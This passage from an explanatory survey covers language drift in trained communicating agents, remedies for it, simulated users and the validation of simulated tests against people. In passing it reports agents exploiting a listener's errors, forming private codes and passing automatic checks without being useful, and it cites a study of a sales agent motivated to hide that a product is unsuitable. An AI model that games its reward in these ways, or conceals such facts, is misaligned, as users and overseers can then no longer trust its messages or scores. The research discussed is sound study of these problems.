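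A frozen listener makes errors like this by accident, and the agent finds them by trying messages. If the listener keeps learning alongside the agent, the two can also settle on a private code, as self-play agents did in Hanabi.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Researchers use the term "language drift" for this movement away from human usage. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In the paper's game, the agent and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes, with characters called Mike and Jenny, and the agent describes one so that the listener can pick it.

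| Kind of drift | What goes wrong | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The message stops being grammatical | "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times | A general language model finds the message improbable |
| Semantic | Words change their meaning | "the tent is in the tree", where "tree" means the ground | A model that captions the target scene finds the message improbable |
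| Pragmatic | The message is fluent and true, but the agent relies on an interpretation people don't share | "Mike has a hat", when he has one in both scenes | The agent's own listener succeeds more often than people do |

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, also mention functional drift, in which an agent's words stay ordinary but its actions no longer match them. For example, it might agree to one trade and then carry out another.

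### What human listeners understood

Lazaridou and colleagues trained several versions of the agent, each with a listener that learned at the same time. They then collected 400 human judgements per version. The table gives the success rates on pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would score 50%.

| How the agent learned | With its own listener | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English data | 98% | 50% |
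| Captions only, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captions first, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the caption model | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together, low weight on captions | 94% | 71% |
| Captions and reward together, equal weights | 90% | 69% |
| Reward used only to choose among 20 generated captions | 92% | 81% |
| The same, with an explicit model of the listener | 83% | 86% |

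People understood the agent trained only on captions better than any agent whose caption model was changed by the reward, even though the captions-only agent never saw the second scene. Only agents that kept the caption model unchanged did better, and only the last of these did so by a statistically significant margin.

To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers let an agent choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the agent chose captions, its listener succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When training also changed both players' image-processing networks, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

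In this experiment, for example, the listener might have learned to take the caption "Mike has a hat" as "Mike has a yellow hat", or as a comment on the brightness of the picture. The caption would then earn the same reward as one whose ordinary meaning distinguishes the scenes, so nothing in training favours the clearer one.

People did only modestly worse. If each figure comes from 400 judgements, as in the main comparison, a 4-point difference would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The simulated listener improved by 8 points while people did not improve, which is stronger evidence for a private understanding.

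Freezing the listener prevents such pacts. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their agents with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions chosen to tell the scenes apart. Three agents then succeeded more often with people, rising from 69% to 75%, from 81% to 86% and from 86% to 87%, while the fourth fell from 71% to 68%. The agent that rose from 81% to 86% scored 93% with the frozen listener, so it had probably still learned to exploit some of that listener's errors.

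### Listeners that are too confident

A listener should be unsure about a message unlike any it has seen. In *Calibrate your listeners!*, Wang and colleagues showed what happens when a listener is overconfident about such messages. Their agent described one of three pictures of coloured shapes to a frozen neural listener. The agent's vocabulary was either 15 words or the roughly 51,000 word pieces used by the language model GPT-2. Since a message could have ten pieces, the larger vocabulary allowed about 10⁴⁷ full-length messages, but the listener had trained on only 15,000 games.

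With the small vocabulary, the agent succeeded in 90% of new games with its training listener and 80% with new listeners. With the large vocabulary, it succeeded in 94% of new games with its training listener but only 36% with new listeners, where guessing would score 33%. Only 1% of the word pieces it used in the large-vocabulary case came from the ordinary vocabulary for these pictures. Testing the agent on new pictures with the same listener would not have revealed this failure.

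The remedy was to train the agent with several listeners and average their answers:

$$L(t\mid m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}L_j(t\mid m),$$

where *m* is the message and *t* the target. Each listener trained separately on different data. They all understand "red circle", but they are likely to misread nonsense in different ways. If three listeners give the red circle probabilities of 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 on reading "lamp lamp seven", the average is 0.34 and the loss is 1.09. The ordinary phrase still has a loss of about 0.05, so the agent now prefers it.

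Wang and colleagues also tried dropout, a method that needs less compute. It switches off a random 10% of a single network's units on each pass and averages the answers. The listener remained overconfident and the agent could not communicate with new listeners, probably because all the passes use the same learned weights and so tend to make the same mistakes.

As the ensemble grew from one listener to 30, the agent's accuracy with new listeners approached its accuracy with the training listeners. The share of ordinary word pieces rose to 48%, but the rest were still foreign to the task, and the agent often repeated the shape words it did use. The ensemble therefore reduced drift but did not eliminate it.

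The new listeners in this test were neural networks trained on the same kind of descriptions, not people. An agent could exploit an error the networks shared without losing accuracy in the test.

### Keeping the agent close to human messages

A developer can also restrict the agent directly. One method starts from a language model π₀ trained on human text and penalises the agent for moving away from it. In its usual form, the agent's policy π maximises

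$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}\left[r(m)\right]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\right),$$

where *r*(*m*) is the reward for a message and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best policy gives each message a probability proportional to π₀(*m*) exp(*r*(*m*)/λ). A message that people would almost never write therefore stays rare unless its reward is very much higher.

The penalty doesn't prevent pragmatic drift. Suppose π₀ gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.10 and "Mike has a yellow hat" 0.02, and the agent's listener has learned to understand both. Both sentences earn the same reward, so the agent says the vague one five times as often as the clear one. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment, the penalty raised the average log probability of the messages from −442 to −11.75, close to the −8.63 of the original caption model. Structural drift almost disappeared, but people still understood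 the agent less often than they understood the original model.

Mixing in supervised data means practising on human messages throughout training. The agent minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{human}},$$

where *L*_task is its loss in the game, *L*_human is the cross-entropy on human messages, and α is the weight on those messages (not the rationality parameter). If the data pair each message with what it describes, this practice helps to preserve word meanings as well as grammar. Text without such pairs protects mainly grammar. Neither kind tells the agent what a person would infer when choosing between two particular scenes.

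The approach that did best with people leaves the language model frozen and uses the reward only to choose among its messages. The model proposes 20 captions for the target. In the more successful version, the agent then chooses caption *m* with probability

$$\pi(m)\propto \hat L(t\mid m)\,\pi_0(m\mid t),$$

where *L̂* is the agent's own learned estimate of how a listener would respond. This resembles the pragmatic speaker in the Rational Speech Acts model, except that the speaker there has a given listener. The method depends on good candidates. If none of the 20 captions distinguishes the two scenes, no choice among them will help, and Lazaridou and colleagues expected this to be a greater problem with general-purpose language models.

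If the agent chooses among captions that people wrote about the target, structural and semantic drift are ruled out, provided the captions are accurate. But people have to write captions for every situation the agent may face, and the "Mike has a hat" experiment shows that pragmatic drift can remain.

### Seeded iterated learning

Seeded iterated learning needs human data only at the start. It takes its idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Regular patterns are easier to learn from a limited number of examples than arbitrary exceptions, so learners tend to pass on the regular ones. Lu and colleagues apply this to a speaking agent and its listener, both already trained on human language:

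1. Copy the current pair, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited number of steps, which improves their score but lets their language begin to drift.
3. Have the teacher speaker produce messages for many situations, and train the student speaker to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Freeze the student speaker while the student listener adapts to it, then return to the first step.

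The length of each phase matters. Teachers that train for too long pass on a language that has already drifted, while training them too briefly means that imitation keeps interrupting their progress on the task. A student that copies its teacher too completely also picks up the teacher's peculiarities.

Lu and colleagues tested the method in a translation game in which one network translates French into English and another translates that English into German. Training rewards only the German, so the English can drift. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

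Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the English. Mixing in supervised data with a low weight (α = 0.1) raised the German score by 11.8 points, but the English drifted. Increasing the weight to α = 5 kept the English intact but left the German score 3.6 points below that of seeded iterated learning.

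The English messages also became more probable under a separate language model, and an image-search program matched them to the right pictures as often as before, which is evidence against structural and semantic drift. When the researchers stopped the cycle and returned to ordinary joint training, the English score fell sharply, so the protection lasts only while the method is running. Rare words still caused errors, and no people had to act on the translations.

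A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that training with supervised data mixed in could collapse at a late stage, while agents trained by seeded iterated learning became worse at predicting human text. The paper combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | Structural drift | Semantic drift | Pragmatic drift |
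|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving a pretrained model | Limits it | Limits it if the model sees the target | Doesn't prevent it |
| Mixing in supervised data | Limits it | Limits it if messages are paired with targets | Doesn't prevent it |
| Choosing among accurate human-written messages | Prevents it | Prevents it | Doesn't prevent it |
| Seeded iterated learning | Limits it | Limits it | Untested |
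| Ensemble of frozen listeners | Partly limits it | Limits it | Untested with people |

### What fixed word meanings can prevent

A Rational Speech Acts listener with a fixed table of word meanings blocks most semantic drift. Suppose the agent says "tree" to describe a tent on the ground. If the table marks the word as false of that scene, the listener gives the scene a probability of zero and the agent's loss is infinite. The agent also gains nothing by using a word that isn't in the table. This protection disappears if a neural network supplies the meanings, because a network gives some interpretation to any string of words.

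The table doesn't keep the agent's questions grammatical. If each extra word reduces its reward, the agent may shorten "Is it a cat?" to "is cat?", unless the developer allows only complete sentences.

Pragmatic drift can also occur, because the listener reasons about what else the agent could have said. In the game with two faces, an agent trained with a pragmatic listener learns to say "glasses" for the hatless face, but a person who takes the word literally has to guess between the two faces.

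This listener can't develop a private convention with the agent about the picture's brightness, as a learning network can, so any private interpretation has to follow from the model's assumptions. Refitting the rationality parameter to the agent's own messages would weaken that safeguard. A fully trained agent always says "hat" when there is one, so the best-fitting value grows without limit and the listener becomes certain of an inference that many people don't make. The parameter should be fitted to human messages and stay fixed while the agent trains. These conclusions follow from the equations. The experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues don't test them, because both used neural listeners.

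### Training with language models as users

Recent conversational agents often train with a large language model playing the user. This simulated user understands far more English than the listeners in the picture games, but it also tolerates odd requests and gives unusually clear answers. An agent can adapt to those habits while still producing grammatical sentences.

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning in five environments, including travel planning and persuasion, with the language model Qwen3-32B simulating the user. To encourage exploration, they removed the penalty for diverging from the original model, so the training had no explicit term to keep the agents' language from drifting.

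They then tested two agents with people. In a game where the agent guesses what the user is thinking of, the smaller agent succeeded 61% of the time with GPT-4o as the user and 78% with people. The larger agent's success rose from 56% to 78%. Much of the difference probably came from the users, since GPT-4o typically answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" while people volunteered hints. The agents could understand helpful people, but the test included no untrained agent, so we can't tell whether training improved performance with them.

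Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did make that comparison. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One user was a language model instructed to play a person, the usual choice in earlier work, including the 2025 collaboration method CollabLLM. Another was the same language model further trained on what people had written to chatbots, which makes it a fitted model. Other language models judged each conversation and supplied the reward.

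In the human trial, 283 people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns. At each turn they saw a reply from each of two assistants and chose the better one. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fitted user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing user.

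Participants often found the assistant trained with the role-player thorough but stiff and heavy on bullet points. They more often called the other assistant personal and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long or too literary. These comments suggest how training changed the assistants' language, but they don't measure drift. The reward came from judges with their own stylistic preferences, so the simulated user may not be the only cause of these differences.

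Making the role-player more realistic helped on WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. An assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. The win rate rose to 61.3% when each training conversation began with a real person's request and the role-player was given a personality, such as impatience. Training with the fitted user raised it to 68.4%. Using a larger language model as the role-player brought no significant gain, so more fluent simulated speech evidently doesn't make up for a lack of human data. Enlarging the fitted user, by contrast, raised its win rate to 75.0%.

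*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also compares prompted and learned simulated users. Every assistant trained in the study improved on the original, but the improvement was measured with WildBench's checklists rather than in conversations with people.

Language models playing users also make tasks too easy. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that an agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% when leading language models played the users. They trained their own simulated user on human conversations and on people's reports of why they wrote each message. They also trained it to show 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements partway through or not answering a clarifying question. Agents trained with this simulated user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user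 when tested with nine other users, all simulated.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a simpler way to make users less cooperative. A program rewrites precise requests as vague ones, and the agent learns to ask for clarification only when it needs to.

A simulated user fitted to human conversations can still become unreliable as the agent's language changes, because its data come from people talking to older chatbots. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But with so few turns, the agent may never learn that asking a clarifying question early in a conversation helps later.

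## Checking whether simulated tests rank agents as people do

Developers can use simulated partners to choose between trained agents. The scores will usually differ from those the agents would get with people, but that alone doesn't make the choice wrong. If every agent scores 15 points too high, the best agent in simulation is still the best with people.

### Score level and rank order

Suppose a developer tests four agents with people and with two different simulators.

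| Agent | People | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 | 62 |
| B | 70 | 82 | 64 |
| C | 60 | 85 | 66 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 68 |
| Average | 65 | 83 | 65 |

Simulator 1 ranks the best agent first even though it overestimates the average by 18 points, whereas Simulator 2 gets the average exactly right but ranks the worst agent first.

Write *Hᵢ* for agent *i*'s score with people and *eᵢ* for the simulator's error on that agent. If agent *i* is better than agent *j* with people, the simulator reverses them when

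$$e_j-e_i>H_i-H_j.$$

An error that is the same for every agent doesn't change their ranking. Simulator 1 overestimates B by 12 points and C by 25, and the difference of 13 is larger than B's true lead of 10, so the simulator ranks C above B. Agents with similar scores when tested with people are therefore the easiest to put in the wrong order.

Kendall's rank correlation counts pairs of agents. If *C* pairs are in the same order in both tests, *D* pairs are in opposite orders, and there are *n* agents, then

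$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Simulator 1 reverses one pair out of six, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference *d* between each agent's two ranks. Without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^{2}}{n(n^{2}-1)}.$$

For Simulator 1, B and C are each off by one rank, which gives 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Both measures run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's squares the rank differences, so it falls sharply when one agent is many ranks out of place. Neither measure accounts for how far apart the scores are, so swapping two adjacent agents counts the same whether their scores are nearly equal or very different.

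### Why four agents are too few

Four agents can be ranked in 24 different orders. One matches the human order exactly, and three others have just two neighbouring agents swapped. A simulator that ranked agents at random would reach a τ of 0.67 or more in these 4 orders out of 24, or 17% of the time. With two agents, it would be right half the time. With nine agents, a τ of 0.67 means that 6 of the 36 pairs are reversed, and a random ranking does that well only 0.6% of the time. The planned lunar lander trial compares four types of agent, so even a perfect match could arise by chance one time in 24.

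Human scores are also uncertain. Suppose two agents' true average scores with people differ by 2 points, and a trial estimates each average with a standard error of 2. The trial will rank the agents in the wrong order 24% of the time, and a perfect simulator will then appear to be wrong.

### Coordination agents tested both ways

Few coordination studies publish scores for the same agents both with simulated partners and with people. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) does so for two robots that help someone move two objects to new places in a simulated house. One robot had trained with a single partner that learned alongside it. The other had trained with three scripted partners: one moved the first object, one moved the second, and one moved both.

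The simulated test used ten partners, about a third of which each robot had met in training. In the human test, 30 people controlled the human character. Each completed ten episodes alone and ten with each robot. The results depend on the measure:

- **Success.** In simulation, the pair finished the task about 51% of the time with the single-partner robot and 72% with the other. With people, both robots succeeded every time.
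- **Speed.** In simulation, the single-partner robot was slightly ahead. It also led with people, who worked 34% faster with it than alone, compared with 23% for the other robot. The difference between the robots in the number of steps was not statistically significant.
- **Share of the work.** The robot trained with three partners moved more of the objects in both tests. With people, it moved 44% and the other robot 36%.

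Puig and colleagues conclude that the automated test can indicate how robots will rank with people. The evidence is thin, because two robots give only one pair to compare. The simulated test can also mislead, since a developer who chose by its success rates would have rejected the robot that was at least as fast with people.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* compares more agents and introduces a method that varies the training partners by penalising each one for getting close to certain situations, such as standing in a particular part of the kitchen. Each partner has to find another way to do the task, and the agent learns to work with all of these partners. The study tested seven training methods in five Overcooked kitchens, with behaviour-cloned human proxies and with 40 people. Each person played a one-minute game with an agent from every method in every kitchen, without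 knowing which method had produced the agent.

The state-blocking agent came first in all five kitchens with both the proxies and the people. This is good evidence that testing with the proxies could identify a clear winner. The paper shows the scores only as bar charts, so readers can't calculate an exact correlation between the proxy and human scores for the other six methods.

It does give numbers for a different comparison. The table shows each method's average score in cross-play, where its agents played with agents from other training runs of the same method, and the average number of soups delivered per game with a person. The cross-play averages are calculated here from the scores for the five kitchens.

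| Training method | Cross-play score | Deliveries with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 278.6 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 223.8 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 153.8 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153.4 | 1.4 |
| E3T, which mixes random moves into the partner's play | 126.4 | 2.6 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 107.6 | 2.1 |

Simulated tests and tests with people rank 7 of the 15 pairs of agents in the same order and 7 in opposite orders. The remaining pair is tied in the tests with people, so τ is 0. All five pairs that include the state-blocking agent are in the same order, but 7 of the 10 pairs among the other five agents are reversed.

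Part of the disagreement arises because one kitchen has much higher scores than the rest and dominates the cross-play average. If each score is divided by the self-play agents' score with their own copies in the same kitchen, τ rises to 0.4. The test also gave each method different partners, because every agent played with others produced by the same method. This kind of cross-play shows whether a method produces compatible agents, but a developer shouldn't expect it to rank methods as people would.

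### Proxies in Hanabi

In Hanabi, cross-play and a human proxy also rank some training methods differently. In the study by Cui and colleagues, the two tests put 8 of the 10 pairs of methods in the same order (τ = 0.6). The other two pairs both included other-play, which ranked third of five in cross-play and last with the proxy.

It is unclear which result is closer to what people would experience. The board game players recruited by Hu and colleagues did better with an other-play agent than with a self-play agent, but they didn't play with any level-k agents. The proxy copies people who were playing with other people, so an other-play agent's unusual hints may lead the proxy into situations missing from its data, where a real player could adjust.

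A developer can first check whether a Hanabi proxy predicts moves in games by people whose recordings were left out of its training data, and whether two copies of it score about as well together as two people do. These checks measure how closely the proxy resembles people playing with people, but not whether it ranks agents as people do. Checking the ranking requires agents that people have also played with.

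The three rule-based agents in the study by Fukushima and colleagues provide a small test of whether a proxy ranks agents as people do. The proxy's cards should fail least often with Full and most often with Outer, as people's cards did. A different order would be a clear warning about the proxy. Getting the order right would be only weak evidence in its favor, since a random ranking of three agents is right one time in six.

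### Language models as test users

Larger comparisons exist for conversational agents. These comparisons use language models rather than cognitive models as simulated users, so the results show how a simulated test can go wrong, but not how often a test built on a cognitive model would.

Two studies used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent has to change a booking or an order according to company policy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the customer's role in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. These simulators were more cooperative than people and often supplied all the details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared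 with 15% of people's.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent the same and changed only the language model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who tested two agents with different simulated customers could easily mistake a gap of this size for a difference between the agents.

They also recruited people in four countries for 18 tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. The agent succeeded with participants in the United States 45.2% of the time on average, close to the simulated average of 50%. But the errors were larger at particular levels of difficulty, and they went in both directions. On tasks where the agent always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded with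 only 39.0%. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably chance, because the agent could have failed all five simulated runs of a task through bad luck.

The error was also larger for some users than for others. Across difficulty levels, the simulated and human success rates differed by 11.7 percentage points on average for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent could therefore rank first in simulation because it suits one group, but rank lower among the people who will use it.

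Both studies held the agent fixed for their main results, so they show that simulated tests can produce wrong scores, but not that they rank agents in the wrong order. Their findings do suggest how the order could change. Suppose agent A asks for missing details and succeeds 70% of the time with everyone. Agent B succeeds 85% of the time when the customer volunteers everything and 50% of the time otherwise. If simulated customers always volunteer everything, B scores 15 points higher than A. If only half of real customers do, B averages 67.5% with them, which is lower than A's 70%.

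*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on whether simulated tests rank agents in the same order as people do. The benchmark tests how well a language model handles another person's emotions, for example when it must refuse a request or win back trust after a mistake. After each reply, a simulated user updates two numbers, one for how upset it is and one for how willing it is to engage. The model's score depends on their final values.

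The researchers ranked 15 models with two simulated users, played by Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. People then talked with pairs of unnamed models in the same scenario and chose the one that handled it better, producing more than 4,000 judgements. When the researchers left out each simulator's score for its own model, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.82 for the Qwen simulator and 0.70 for the DeepSeek one. The simulators' correlation with each other was higher, at 0.93, so it overstated how well they agreed with people.

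The Qwen simulator also matched people's rankings less well among the top models, and much of its overall Spearman correlation of 0.82 comes from identifying the weakest ones. By the published ranks, it put 74 of 91 pairs of models in the same order as people did. Among the nine models it ranked highest, it did so for only 21 of 36 pairs, and the correlation falls to 0.35.

The simulator ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, but people ranked it fourth. People ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, and the gap between the two models' ratings implies that they would prefer it to Claude about 60% of the time. Relying on the simulator would therefore have meant choosing a worse model, though not a disastrously worse one.

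For some design decisions, simulated tests could favor the option that works worse with people. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, ran 2,000 simulated conversations and a parallel study with 290 people. The agent's goals partly conflicted with the user's, as in a salary negotiation. They varied several of the agent's traits, including whether the user could see some of its private reasoning.

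In one scenario, a sales agent had a reason to hide that a product was unsuitable. With simulated users, showing the reasoning lowered the agent's truthfulness, as rated by a language model, and the user's financial benefit, but with people it raised both. In the job negotiations, the user's personality mattered more than the agent's traits when users were simulated, but less when they were people.

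These contrasts are tentative because the analysis estimated the strength of effects without significance tests and had only about 12 people per version of the agent in each scenario. Almost all participants were also agreeable by the study's measure, so any effect of agreeableness would be hard to detect.

### What reverses a ranking

Training an agent with a simulator makes that simulator a less reliable test of the agent. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters using the Qwen simulator. Its score with that simulator rose from 3.4 to 28.7, higher than any of the 15 original models. Its score with the DeepSeek simulator also rose, from 5.8 to 18.9, so the training clearly helped, but that score would place it only eighth among the same models. The human comparison covered only the original models, so it doesn't show where people would have ranked the trained one.

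Tuning causes a milder form of the same problem. If a developer tries 50 settings and keeps the one with the highest simulated score, that score will partly reflect luck and the simulator's quirks, even if the agent never trained with the simulator.

Using one language model as both agent and simulated user can also distort the ranking. Qwen3-Max came third with its own simulator, eleventh with DeepSeek's and eighth with people. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second with its own simulator, tenth with Qwen's and ninth with people. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, another recent Qwen model, showed no clear advantage with the Qwen simulator, ranking seventh with it and sixth with both the DeepSeek simulator and people. One case can't rule out an advantage for models from the same family, so using a simulator from a different developer is still safer.

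Agents whose success rates differ widely in simulation can perform more similarly with people, because people adapt. In the Habitat study, people worked out what the robot was trying to do, changed their own plans and moved out of its way. This won games that the simulated partners would have lost, and it helped the robot with the lower simulated success rate most. Tests with a partner that can't adapt therefore overstate the advantage of agents that do all the adapting themselves. But if people find adapting tiring, success rates with people won't show a real difference between the agents.

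The order may also change because the test measures something people don't care about. In τ-bench, the automatic score depends mainly on whether the database ends in exactly the expected state. Zhou and colleagues found that people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An agent could rise in the ranking by passing the check without becoming more useful.

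People's preferences in emotional support are harder to score. Zhu and colleagues noticed that people liked how Gemini presented a problem as one to solve together, and disliked it when Kimi K2.6 revealed its inner monologue. The simulators seem to have given these habits less weight than people did. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, a language model rated the sales agent as more truthful when the agent's reasoning was visible, but the people who had talked with the agent rated it as less truthful. Changing how the simulated user behaves would not fix a ranking that uses the wrong measure.

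### Validating a simulator as a test

The validation should come before the developer relies on the simulator to compare new agents:

1. **Choose the decision and the measure.** A simulator that ranks agents correctly by speed may not rank them by how much people like working with them. If preference matters, ask people which agent they would choose.
2. **Collect at least eight or nine agents.** Include different training methods and some agents of similar quality. Exclude agents that trained with the simulator, were tuned on it or use the same language model.
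3. **Test all of them on the same tasks with people and with the simulator.** People can do a smaller set of tasks, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, provided it covers every type of task and a range of difficulty. The simulator's settings must stay the same for every agent.
4. **Measure how consistent the human ranking is.** Divide the participants at random into two groups, rank the agents separately with each, and calculate τ between the two rankings. If the groups agree only at 0.6, a simulator that reaches 0.6 may be about as good as the data can show.
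5. **Calculate τ for all the agents, then for the best ones and for each group of users.** Repeat the calculation many times with participants drawn at random from the sample, allowing repeats. This shows how much the result depends on who took part.
6. **Confirm the result with new agents and new people.** A developer who tries ten simulators and keeps the one with the highest τ has tuned the simulator to the first set of agents. The check also needs repeating when agents start doing things that none of the tested ones did.

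Making the simulator seem more human does not replace these steps. Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to correct differences they had found between it and people. In a small trial with 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more realistic, but it resembled people less overall and predicted the agent's success less accurately.

The Qwen simulator's rankings were good enough to rule out weak models but not to choose reliably among strong ones. A shortlist of its top five, leaving out Qwen3-Max, would have included the model that people ranked first but not the one they ranked second. A shortlist of seven would have included people's top four. A developer can use a simulator like this to reduce 50 versions of an agent to a manageable number for a human trial, as long as the shortlist is long enough to allow for errors in the ranking.

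The simulator can also help detect faults during development, such as a new version that suddenly scores far below the last one. A person should then look at the failures, because some may disappear when the agent works with people, as those in the Habitat test did. Choosing between two leading agents with similar scores requires a test with people. So does any claim about how often an agent will succeed, unless the validation has also shown that the simulator predicts scores accurately for similar agents, tasks and users.

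## Testing the trained agent with people and measuring what is lost

An agent that scores 100 with its simulated partner may score only 70 with people. The difference of 30 is its transfer gap. With μ as the simulated partner and *h* as a person drawn from the intended users, it is

$$G(\pi)=J(\pi,\mu)-J(\pi,h).$$

The tests with simulated partners and with people need the same task, starting states, time limit and score. Otherwise, the difference between their results also reflects differences in setup. In the study of Fictitious Co-Play, Strouse and colleagues ran simulated games for 540 steps and human games for 300. Their agent delivered an average of 10.6 soups with a human proxy. Scaling by length gives 5.9 soups in 300 steps, or 5.3 if the first 60 steps of any game are spent getting started. Most of the difference between 10.6 and the human score would therefore come from the shorter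 game.

### The gap and the improvement can disagree

Suppose a developer tests two new agents and a self-play agent in the same kitchen.

| | With the simulated partner | With people | Transfer gap | Improvement over self-play, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 60 | 40 | 20 | – |
| Agent A | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Agent B | 65 | 55 | 10 | 15 |

Agent B has the smaller gap, but people do much better with agent A. The gap measures how far the simulated score overstates an agent's performance with people, so it is useful for judging the simulator. To choose an agent, the developer should compare the scores each agent gets when paired with people.

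Two more baselines help interpret those scores. If a person working alone scores 50, the self-play agent is worse than no agent. If two people score 80 together, agent A provides 20 of the 30 points that a second person would add, and agent B provides 5. The Minecraft trial included both kinds of baseline, a person alone and an expert human helper. Some tasks can't have a solo baseline because one person can't complete them, such as cooking in a kitchen where a counter separates the onions from the pot.

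Part of any gap comes from people being harder to work with than the simulated partner, and the rest is the agent's regret. Nobody knows the best policy for real people, so the developer can't calculate the regret exactly. But agent A scored 15 points more than agent B with the same people, so agent B's regret is at least 15.

### Designing a fair comparison

Four trials with cooking games illustrate the main choices. Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play in 2021. The other three tested newer agents:

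- **TALENTS** sorts the play of trained agents into a few types and practises with partners of each type. During a game, it works out which type its partner most resembles. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* reports the trial.
- **PIP**, short for Predicting Intention of Partner, is for players who can't see the whole kitchen. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, limited each player's view to a 7-by-7 window. Their agent estimates where its hidden partner is and what the partner will do next.
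- **CECP**, or Cross-Environment Co-Play, comes from the study in which Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens. The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

| Trial | People | Agents per person | Games per person | Length of a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 114 | 5 | 20 | 300 steps |
| TALENTS | 119 | 3 | 3 | 4 minutes |
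| PIP | 66 | 3 | 3 | 1,200 steps |
| CECP | 73 | 6 | 6 | 200 steps |

In all four trials, each person played with several agents. People differ a great deal in skill, so if each agent had been tested with a different group, an agent whose group happened to include more experienced players would have looked better.

The same method can produce a good agent in one training run and a poor one in the next. Suppose agents' scores with people have a standard deviation of 10 points across runs of the same method. If the trial uses one agent per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of at least 14 points, however many people take part. With eight agents per method, that minimum falls to 5. Zhang and colleagues drew each person's agent at random from eight training runs, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* used five runs.

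**Order and practice.** If people improve by 4 points from one game to the next, an agent that always comes second scores 4 points higher just because people have practiced. With two agents, half the participants should start with each. With three, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB put every agent in every position equally often. But B comes directly after A in two of them and A never comes directly after B, so habits that people pick up from A affect B's score more than habits from B affect A's. Using all six possible orders avoids this.

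Practice beforehand reduces the problem. Yang and colleagues gave participants a guided tutorial and 60 seconds of free play, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) gave 30 people unlimited practice time.

**Exclusions.** The TALENTS researchers collected data from 119 people and removed those who were inactive or failed trap questions. If they used the standard calculation for this design, the published degrees of freedom imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. Exclusions can bias the result if a bad agent makes people give up. If 80 people score 50 with an agent and 20 give up and score 0, the true average is 40, but dropping those who gave up raises it to 50. Researchers should set the exclusion rules before the trial and report the result with and without exclusions, since the choice can decide whether a difference is significant,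 as it did in the trial by Carroll and colleagues.

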